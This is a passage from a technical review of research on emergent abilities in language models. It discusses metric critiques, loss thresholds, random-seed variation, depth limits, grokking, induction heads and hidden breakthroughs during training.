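Berti and colleagues object to edit distance in particular. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit, the smallest possible edit distance for a wrong answer, but it is off by 7,000. Edit distance may therefore favor answers with more matching digits over answers that are numerically closer. It may also reward progress on the easy part of the task, since the last digit of a sum can be found without carrying. Havlík argues more generally that the dispute depends on what a metric shows about mastery of the task as well as on its mathematical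 form.

These objections are sound for judging a calculator, but they are weaker against the metric critique, which uses edit distance to test whether the model was changing before its exact answers improved. A rising share of correct digits shows that it was, whether or not the answers are useful. For takeoff, a gradual change in the model means that a suitable measurement could have given warning, but a sudden rise in correct answers may still have sudden practical effects.

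According to the ReFORM slides, it is unclear whether many of the abilities people care about depend smoothly on token probabilities. This is less of a problem for arithmetic, where answers can be checked token by token. A proof or a working program can take many forms, so the probability of one reference answer is a poor guide to whether the model can produce any correct one.

### Multiple-choice tests and a threshold in the loss

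Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the metric critique and thought it incomplete. Five of their eight main graphs show classification tasks, which don't require long answers that a small error could spoil. They added that a jump in final-answer accuracy doesn't explain why the quality of a model's intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

The most thorough study of this question is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. All three models had the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained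 model, and tested it on twelve tasks.

Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss. On eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and factual questions, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens. Their scores mostly followed the same curves, and none rose clearly above chance on the four tasks that improved late.

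The multiple-choice format alone does not explain the delay. RACE, a reading test, presents its questions in much the same way as MMLU, and scores on it rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks on which scores rose late are harder, because they need specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The delay on MMLU is also not due to a small number of questions. The test has 14,042, so guessing typically produces a score within half a point of 25%.

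Du and colleagues tested the metric critique by re-scoring the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. On both metrics, the models beat guessing only after the loss fell below the threshold.

The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but the models did better than guessing only once the loss had crossed it. For questions with several options, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A, and is right a quarter of the time, scores 1.5 on average. Always giving each option a probability of 0.25 instead lowers the score to 0.75, still without using any information in the question. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level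 of guessing, and the improvement before the threshold supports Schaeffer and colleagues less than it first appears to.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LaMDA's four re-scored tasks, which offer two, two, four and five options. They infer from the size of the published numbers that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If they did, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model would do better. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models becoming less overconfident, as in the log-probabilities that Wei and colleagues examined.

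Xia and colleagues had also found smooth improvement on almost all BIG-bench tasks when they measured the perplexity of the correct options. Du and colleagues reply that the perplexity of the wrong options fell too, and that the two perplexities diverged only near the end of training.

These results lead Du and colleagues to a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. It also accounts for thresholds in size. Suppose the loss with a fixed amount of training text is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor, N₀ is a constant and α is now positive. An ability with a threshold at loss η then appears once the model has at least

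N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Nothing abrupt happens to the loss at that size. If η is below L∞, no increase in parameters alone will produce the ability.

The thresholds come from one family of models, and loss values are hard to compare between models trained on different text or with different tokenization. The public LLaMA results that Du and colleagues used as a check cover question answering and common sense, not the four late tasks. Du and colleagues also tried continuous metrics only on the two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, so the study is weaker evidence about GSM8K, which uses exact match. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with the same perplexity differed greatly in what they could do, so loss doesn't fully predict ability outside a controlled comparison. Even so, the MMLU and C-Eval results rule out all-or-nothing marking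 of single questions as the sole cause of the late start. They also fit the finding that copies of a small model trained from different random starts can split into successes and failures even under a continuous metric.

### Smoothness in hindsight

Wei objected in 2023 that finding a smooth metric after the large models exist is easier than using one to forecast what they will do. He said a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it predicted exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, but he had seen no substantial evidence of one doing so. He wrote that developers could predict GPT-4's loss from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while some other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. His objection has since weakened because later forecasting work has made progress with answer probabilities.

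Exact match is hard to forecast partly because per-token accuracy is raised to the power of the answer's length, which makes a smooth curve look sharp and also magnifies forecast errors. If a forecaster expects a larger model to get each token right with probability 0.95, give or take 0.02, exact match on a ten-token answer could be anywhere from 48% to 74%.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, explains how both sides can be right. Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, so the same progress looks gradual when measured by height and sudden when measured by success.

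Many tasks have no such obvious measure. Reasoning often takes a series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. A model completes a twenty-step task about 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable. A researcher who knows the steps can test them separately and multiply their success rates. Barak argues that people often cannot break a task into predictable parts before someone has solved it. They may know exactly what loss a larger model will reach but not which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

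Smooth progress may also be visible only inside the network. Barak cites his own work with colleagues on learning parities, in which a network must determine whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. The loss, a continuous metric, dropped as abruptly as the error rate, although the weights on the relevant inputs had been growing more gradually.

### Which cases each side explains

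The metric critique best explains why small models appear to have no ability on tasks with long, exact answers. Their scores of zero often reflect strict marking and short tests. The critique also fully explains the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues created themselves in image networks.

Strict marking helps to explain GPT-3's low scores on three-digit sums below 6.7 billion parameters, but improvement also seems to have sped up at about that size. According to the critique's formula, the negative logarithm of exact-match accuracy is the length of the answer times the loss per token, so it should fall along a single power law as models grow. Brown and colleagues' results instead fit two power laws. Each doubling in size cuts the negative logarithm by about 5% between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and by nearly half between 6.7 billion and 175 billion. A power law drawn through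 the results at 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters predicts 8.0% accuracy at 13 billion, close to the 8.4% that Brown and colleagues measured.

This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a model outputs its most probable answer, it gets a question right only once the correct answer becomes the most probable, and the formula leaves out this threshold. Still, the pattern resembles the one in a rival account by Caballero and colleagues, in which performance follows a power law with one or more breaks. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that such breaks may make some abilities appear abruptly, while others only seem to.

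The critique does not explain why improvement on MMLU and C-Eval starts late or why the transliteration loss has a kink. It also does not explain why scores on some tasks fall over several model sizes before rising. Wei regards these tasks as especially clear examples of emergence. If the probability of each correct token rises steadily with size, the exact-match score must rise too, so a score that falls first means the models really were getting worse at the task.

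Schaeffer and colleagues could not re-score several of the best-known cases, including Gopher's jump on TruthfulQA and PaLM's on Word in Context, because they had no access to Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but these measures describe a model's text rather than its success at a task.

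The jumps that remain after re-scoring are also less sudden than the original graphs suggest. In Du and colleagues' results, accuracy on MMLU rises gradually from 25% as the loss falls below 2.2. The ability is still emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, but a developer who tested each checkpoint would see the scores begin to rise and would have time to track the increase.

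## Controlled experiments on why an ability appears at a given size

Scaling graphs of large models cannot show why an ability appears at one size and not another. These models cost too much to train repeatedly, and outsiders cannot change the training data. Researchers have therefore turned to small networks, where they can vary the random starting point, the number of layers or the mixture of training text and see whether performance jumps.

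### Many training runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on addition, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random starting parameters and usually the order of the training data. The networks were small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

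At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that got almost none of the longer sums right and one that got a large share of them right. As the networks grew wider or deeper, the share of successful copies mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those copies. But the most common result stayed near zero until successes became more common than failures, and then it jumped.

The following made-up figures show how this affects a graph with one model per size. In them, a failed run scores 0% and a successful run scores 90%.

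| Network | Chance that a run succeeds | Average accuracy over many runs | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 35% | 32% | 0% |
| Third | 65% | 59% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 71% chance of seeing accuracy make a single jump from 0% to 90%, which could come at any of the three steps up in size. There is a 25% chance that accuracy falls at least once as size increases. In a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues picked out one seed whose results jumped with size and another whose results rose almost in a straight line. Sharing a seed number does not meaningfully link networks of different sizes, so each curve is one random draw per size.

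The counting task also provided a new explanation for scores that fall before they rise. Over some range of widths, average accuracy fell as the networks grew because fewer copies succeeded, although the successful copies kept getting better. A dip in a published curve could therefore come from a lower chance of success or one unlucky run, even if larger models are not generally worse at the task.

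Exact-match scoring alone might have produced the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. For each sum, they took the loss on the correct token to which the network gave the lowest probability, then averaged these losses over all the sums. This score has no cutoff, so small differences in token loss between copies can produce only small differences in the score. The two groups remained, which means that the failing copies gave some correct tokens a much lower probability than the successful copies did. An average over all tokens could hide this difference, because even a failing copy gets most tokens right.

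Each network's success or failure is therefore real, but no exact size separates the two.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the last attention layer and output layer of each with random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero while others reached 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above 25% with the same mixture. The smaller model's copies also fell into separate groups by their loss on the answers, but their loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, which shows that copies with nearly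 the same overall loss can differ sharply in one ability.

These copies differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, and most of their layers came from the same pretrained model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a large model's knowledge of law or medicine depends on its random seed.

Greater size did not always lead to the right solution either. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The two rules give different questions for sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Networks with three layers got about 70% of such sentences right, applying neither rule consistently. Most copies with six layers got all of them right, but some had learned the simpler rule and got none right.

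Fully trained language models show the same dependence on chance. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the open Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size trained from different random seeds. On one task, continuing a repeated list of digits, all ten copies succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some smaller copies never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier in training on average.

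Baherwani and colleagues traced the ability to attention heads that had begun to focus on the relevant earlier tokens. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, the earlier version could do the task too. They also trained small transformers on artificial problems for which they knew the right attention pattern. Longer inputs made the pattern harder to find, until networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps. Steering attention towards the right positions removed the delay.

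Adding attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern, which would explain why the chance of success rises smoothly with size. If each head had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one head learns the pattern would be 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. The researchers see their results as support for the quantization model, the hypothesis that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt gains. They acknowledge that their Pythia models had under a billion parameters and that the tasks were simple. Ten copies per size also give only a rough estimate of the chance of success.

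### Networks with too few layers

Chance does not explain every failure. In the counting experiment, single-layer networks were almost perfect on sequences as long as those in training, but no copy of any width could handle sequences twice as long. In the addition experiment, highly successful copies first appeared at three layers in the series that varied depth and at two heads per layer in the series that varied width. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. Most copies succeeded only at larger sizes, so a curve based on single runs can overestimate the size an ability needs.

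Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, derives a minimum number of layers for a task he calls retrieval, in which the model has to follow a chain of references. If a is 3, b equals a, and c equals b, finding c takes three steps. The actual questions mix several chains so that the model cannot pick out the only number in the text.

Muşat assumes that one position in the text can draw on another only if they already have some information in common, such as the same symbol. Each attention layer can then at most triple the number of tokens in the chain that a position has gathered. To reach the end of a chain of D steps, a transformer needs at least

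layers ≥ log₃(2D)

A network with fewer layers than the minimum lacks the information it needs to answer in one pass, so further training does not help. The minimum grows with the logarithm of D, so each extra layer triples the chain length the formula allows.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a closely related task. The model finds the previous occurrence of the last letter in a sequence, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this from the new letter for k steps in total. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a, and the previous a is followed by b, so the answer for one step is b. The b before that one is followed by c, so the answer for two steps is c. The researchers proved that about log₂(k) + 2 layers are enough. Their proof that small transformers need a number of layers proportional to log k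 rests on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. They also trained networks of different depths on chains of up to 16 steps.

| Layers | Longest chain Muşat's formula allows | Longest chain learned in Sanford and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 steps | 4 steps |
| 5 | 121 steps | 8 steps |
| 6 | 364 steps | 16 steps (the longest tested) |

In practice, each extra layer roughly doubled the length of chain the networks learned, but these lengths were far below the formula's limit. Muşat expected such a gap because his formula ignores limits on how much information a position can hold and how well training works.

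Depth was also not enough by itself. Muşat trained networks with one to eight layers and found that later steps in a chain required more layers, as expected. But the networks learned the chains only when he rewarded every intermediate answer as well as the final one. When he rewarded only the final answer, none learned even a three-step chain. The networks that succeeded always learned the first step first and built the later steps on it.

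Muşat considers his result a very strong counterargument to the metric critique. He has a point, since a network that cannot reach the relevant information should do no better than guessing under any metric. But the result does not show that any published jump happened this way. The formula allows a 12-layer network to follow chains of more than 265,000 steps, so it cannot explain why a large model fails at a ten-step problem. When Muşat tested large language models on chains of equations, they were almost perfect on chains of up to five steps without writing out any working. A benchmark that mixes short and long chains would also show steady progress as models gained layers, even if each length had its own threshold.

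A network can make up for missing layers in other ways. The proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) covers the one-step version of the task, and it does not rule out a one-layer solution exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can solve it. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer network can follow k steps if it writes out a number of intermediate tokens proportional to k. The minimum depth therefore applies to answers given in one pass, and is less of an obstacle for current models that reason at length before answering.

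### Competition for capacity

A network with enough layers to learn something may still not learn it, because other material takes up its capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with 320,000 invented biographies, each with five facts such as a birth city and an employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens.

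Small models recalled almost none of the facts, but above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. This threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the training mixture. Longer training did not remove the threshold. With 20% biographies, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times.

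Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to how a model must divide limited capacity to minimize its overall loss. Suppose the first unit of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by 100, the second by 50, and the Mth by 100/M, while each unit used for biographies lowers it by 5. Web text is the better use of capacity until the 20th unit, and biographies are better after that. If all the biographies together need 10 units, the best model with 20 units has learned none, and the best model with 30 has learned them all. If biographies were twice as common, each unit used for them would lower the loss by about 10, and the model would start to learn them after 10 units.

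The jump also appeared in the validation loss on biographies, so exact-match scoring did not create it. The jump was predictable because the share of the mixture at which learning begins follows a power law in model size. Gu and colleagues confirmed this for both invented facts and facts from Wikipedia. They saw a similar threshold in the share of biographies in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and thresholds in both size and share when small models learned to calculate the slope of a line.

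Berti and colleagues regard this as an explanation for the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found. They may be right, but nobody knows how much of a large model's training text is relevant to an exam like MMLU, and Gu and colleagues did not test their theory on such broad abilities. Gu and colleagues' experiments show that the threshold depends on the training data as well as the ability. Rewriting the facts in a more compact form, or training on a random subset of them so that each appeared more often, allowed models of the same size to learn many more facts. This may partly explain why some model families gain an ability at a much smaller size than others.

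### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the scaling law and ask what a falling loss implies about a model's skills. They treat text as many short pieces, each of which takes several skills to understand. Their example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations.

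A person is certain of the answer, so the sentence adds nothing to the unavoidable part of the loss. A model that gives each reading a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on the question, all of it avoidable. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's errors on comprehension questions like this one closely track its excess loss, the part above the floor E in the scaling law. They also assume that each piece of text requires skills drawn at random from a long list.

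Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of the pieces of text. If someone joins the pieces in pairs, at most 20% of the pairs contain a mistake. A larger model with half the excess loss misunderstands 5% of the pieces, so at most 10% of its pairs contain a mistake. Each pair of pieces draws on twice as many skills as a single piece, and Arora and Goyal group these skills into pairs. Their theory then guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs of skills as it guarantees the smaller model on single skills.

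Under the Chinchilla scaling law, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so each halving takes about a hundred times more compute.

| Parameters and data | Compute | Excess loss | Skills combined as reliably as one skill at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| × 10 | × 100 | 1/2 | 2 |
| × 100 | × 10,000 | 1/4 | 4 |
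| × 1,000 | × 1,000,000 | 1/8 | 8 |

Most of these combinations would be absent from the training text, so the model would have to combine skills that had not appeared together there. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, while the training text in Arora and Goyal's illustration has 10¹³ tokens.

The theory gives no reason to expect a sudden jump. Arora and Goyal write that "slow emergence" is the more accurate term, since most tasks improve gradually with scale. Someone who tested only tasks that need eight skills might see little progress for a long time, but tasks that need two or four would have improved earlier. Experiments on image generators also suggest that combinations appear later than their parts, because the success rates of the parts multiply.

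But the guarantees are weak. Nobody knows which pieces of text a model will misunderstand, so Arora and Goyal allow the mistakes to fall anywhere and prove that they cannot all be concentrated on a large share of the skills. If a model misunderstands 10% of the pieces and each piece needs eight skills, their basic theorem guarantees only that at least 80% of skills have an error rate below about 31%. With 16 skills per piece, that rate falls to about 24%. Real models may do much better, and the theory does not rule out faster progress. It also cannot predict how quickly the loss falls on a particular kind of text, such as mathematics, and it covers only text similar to the training data. Both limits matter because takeoff depends on abilities such as doing original research.

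In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test. They listed 101 language skills and 100 topics and asked chatbots to combine a random set of skills in a short text. For example, they requested two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a logical deduction and an irrelevant distraction. Most models of the time struggled with three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. They estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination of skills and topic absent from its training text.

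This supports the claim that language models can combine skills in new ways. It does not test the predicted rate, because the chatbots differed in their training data and fine-tuning as well as their size.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu and colleagues proposed that most of the reported jumps come from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Many of the 2022 results came from prompts with such examples, so a larger model could have scored higher because it was better at using the examples, even if it was no better at reasoning.

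Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a set of questions about Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with made-up words, which depends more on knowledge of language than on reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the emergent abilities needed in-context learning. Fine-tuning on instructions improved the models' performance in general but, in their view, did not give them real reasoning ability.

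If the study's conclusion is right, many of the 67 tasks on Wei and colleagues' list would reflect a single change rather than independent jumps, which makes the list weaker evidence that further scaling will keep producing new leaps. On the other hand, one ability that improves performance on dozens of tasks at once is closer to a broad jump in AI progress than dozens of unrelated gains would be. The study does not show why in-context learning improves with size, or whether it does so gradually.

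Lu and colleagues worked with full-size language models, so their results don't depend on extrapolating from small networks. But examples in a prompt also show a model what kind of answer to give. A model that fails without examples may be able to do the task but not answer in the required form, as happened with many of Zhao and colleagues' Qwen copies.

Berti and colleagues question whether the conclusion still holds for newer models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which do far better at mathematics and programming. Developers trained these models specifically to reason step by step, so the models' success is weak evidence about what caused the jumps of 2022. But it suggests that the poor reasoning Lu and colleagues observed was a limit of the models they tested, not of language models in general.

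## Sudden changes within a single training run

Most of the experiments described so far compared networks after training had finished. Researchers can also test one network repeatedly while it trains, and sometimes it gains an ability within a short stretch of the run. They can then look inside the network before, during and after the change to see whether the mechanism behind the ability appeared just as suddenly.

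### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in a network's accuracy on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) first reported the effect in small transformers that learned to fill in tables of arithmetic.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that has only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96. In this system 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97. The researchers gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about which numbers were larger or which were even. They trained it on half of the 9,312 entries in the division table and tested it on the rest.

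The network got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little ability on the test entries until about step 100,000, and became nearly perfect on them only close to step 1,000,000. The rise in test accuracy looks sudden on a logarithmic axis, but it took up as much as nine-tenths of the run. The test loss, a continuous metric, gave no early sign of this improvement, because it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall.

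The delay depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues also trained a network on a related task, combining reorderings of five objects. When the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing each percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait about five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. On one of the more complicated formulas, the network never generalized, even with 95% of the table.

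Networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, needed less than half as much data to generalize as networks trained with most other changes to the method. Such a network keeps large weights only where they reduce the loss enough to offset the decay. But Power and colleagues left weight decay out of the division run to show how late generalization can begin.

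### A mechanism that forms before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The network had learned to add by rotation. On a clock face, adding 5 hours to 10 o'clock means turning the hand through another five-twelfths of a circle, which brings it to 3. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions:

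1. It converts each input number a into the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the right answer gets a cosine of 1 and an answer that is off by one gets 0.998. The network therefore adds up the cosines for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies from the output, and it improved slightly when they deleted all the others.

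They then used the algorithm to build progress measures, quantities that improve before a visible jump and are causally linked to it. To calculate the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the output of a partly trained network, which shows how well rotation works by itself. To calculate the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training sums, which shows how well the network does from memory.

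| Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on test sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network first memorized its training sums. Over the next 8,000 epochs it gradually built the rotation mechanism, while its ordinary losses stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the correct ones on new sums.

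Memorization does not fully explain these sudden changes, though. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, yet both still fell sharply partway through training. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another method of discouraging overfitting. Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay, but it had 25 times as many steps as theirs and used small random batches of data, whose noise can also help a network generalize.

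These progress measures could not have served as a warning. Researchers can calculate them only if they know which frequencies the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure from a trained model and then apply it to earlier stages of training.

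Grokking also depends on how researchers set up training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of task where Power and colleagues had found it. They attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data, but only weights in a middle range work well on new data. A network that starts with large weights therefore generalizes only after they shrink.

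*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a rival account, in which the change is abrupt inside the network too. The network gets stuck in a poor solution, like a ball in a shallow dip, until random noise in training pushes it out. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Doubling the batch size would turn a wait of 100 steps into one of about 10,000. The researchers reproduced grokking in a simplified network that they had deliberately trapped in such a state. This mechanism cannot explain grokking in Nanda and colleagues' network, which trained on all of its data at every step and so had no noise from random batches.

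### Induction heads

Sudden changes also occur in networks trained on ordinary text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic and found that nearly all of them acquired the same mechanism early in the run. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns: if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that marks each token with the one before it. In the sequence "blue kite over blue", the marks are:

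| Token | Mark from the earlier head |
|---|---|
| blue | none |
| kite | comes after "blue" |
| over | comes after "kite" |
| blue | comes after "over" |

To predict the fifth token, the induction head searches for a token marked "comes after 'blue'". It finds "kite" and raises the probability of "kite". The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in the training text.

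Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. At first the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, so the model typically assigned the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference then stayed constant, at about the same value in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models, which lack the earlier layer that induction heads depend on, never developed them and gained little from earlier text.

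The change also shows up as a small bump in the overall loss curve, which briefly steepens and then flattens again. Everywhere else in training, the curve only gets flatter. A narrow skill such as arithmetic would barely move the overall loss, so a visible bump indicates a change that affects a large share of tokens.

Olsson and colleagues illustrated the effect with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After the transition, models were much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

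Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. In small attention-only models, deleting the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from earlier text. In the other experiment, researchers changed the architecture so that a head could use the preceding token directly. One-layer models then went through the transition, and deeper models did so earlier. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and some of it comes from about 15 checkpoints, too few to show whether the mechanism formed before the behaviour changed or at the same time.

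The timing of this transition may be easier to predict than the timing of grokking. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length.

### Learning syntax

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports an abrupt change in a mechanism inside BERT, followed by an abrupt change in the model's behaviour. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. To fill in the last word of "the bird builds ugly nests", it helps to look at "builds" and "ugly", which have a direct grammatical link to "nests".

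In all three runs that the researchers examined closely, attention heads that focus on such grammatical neighbours developed almost entirely within one brief window. Soon afterwards, accuracy began to climb on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The loss fell steeply over the 20,000 to 30,000 steps that included both changes. The changes were still abrupt when they used continuous metrics, so the metric critique does not explain them.

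Chen and colleagues tested whether the ability required the attention pattern by penalizing the model for attending to grammatical neighbours. The pattern did not form, and grammatical ability did not jump. Rewarding the pattern sped up early progress but made the model worse later on.

A model penalized for the pattern during only the first 3,000 steps was better at step 100,000 than one trained normally, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues concluded that the pattern competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns sooner if it cannot rely on grammatical neighbours. Results were worst when they lifted the penalty at around step 6,000, just as the model was adopting the alternative strategy.

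This is the kind of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues' stricter definition of emergence requires, because a new internal organization appears and the ability depends on it. Someone monitoring the attention heads would also have had a short warning before grammar scores jumped.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

Visible drops in the loss are rare, but Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden changes are common and that averaging hides them.

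The researchers looked for these hidden changes by tracking the loss on each token separately and dividing the change in that loss among different directions. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many parameters. The researchers grouped tokens whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction, because those tokens probably depend on the same skill.

One test of the method used a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves produced groups that reflected each digit's position in the answer but not whether the digit required carrying a 1. Digits with a carry made up at most 51% of any group. Splitting the loss by direction produced a group in which digits with a carry made up 97%. About 36% of the groups found this way had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled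 off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups for grammatical constructions, such as the use of "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results support the quantization model, in which a smooth loss is the sum of many abrupt changes, but the definition of a breakthrough is generous. Like Chen and colleagues, Kangaslahti and colleagues place it at the step t that maximizes

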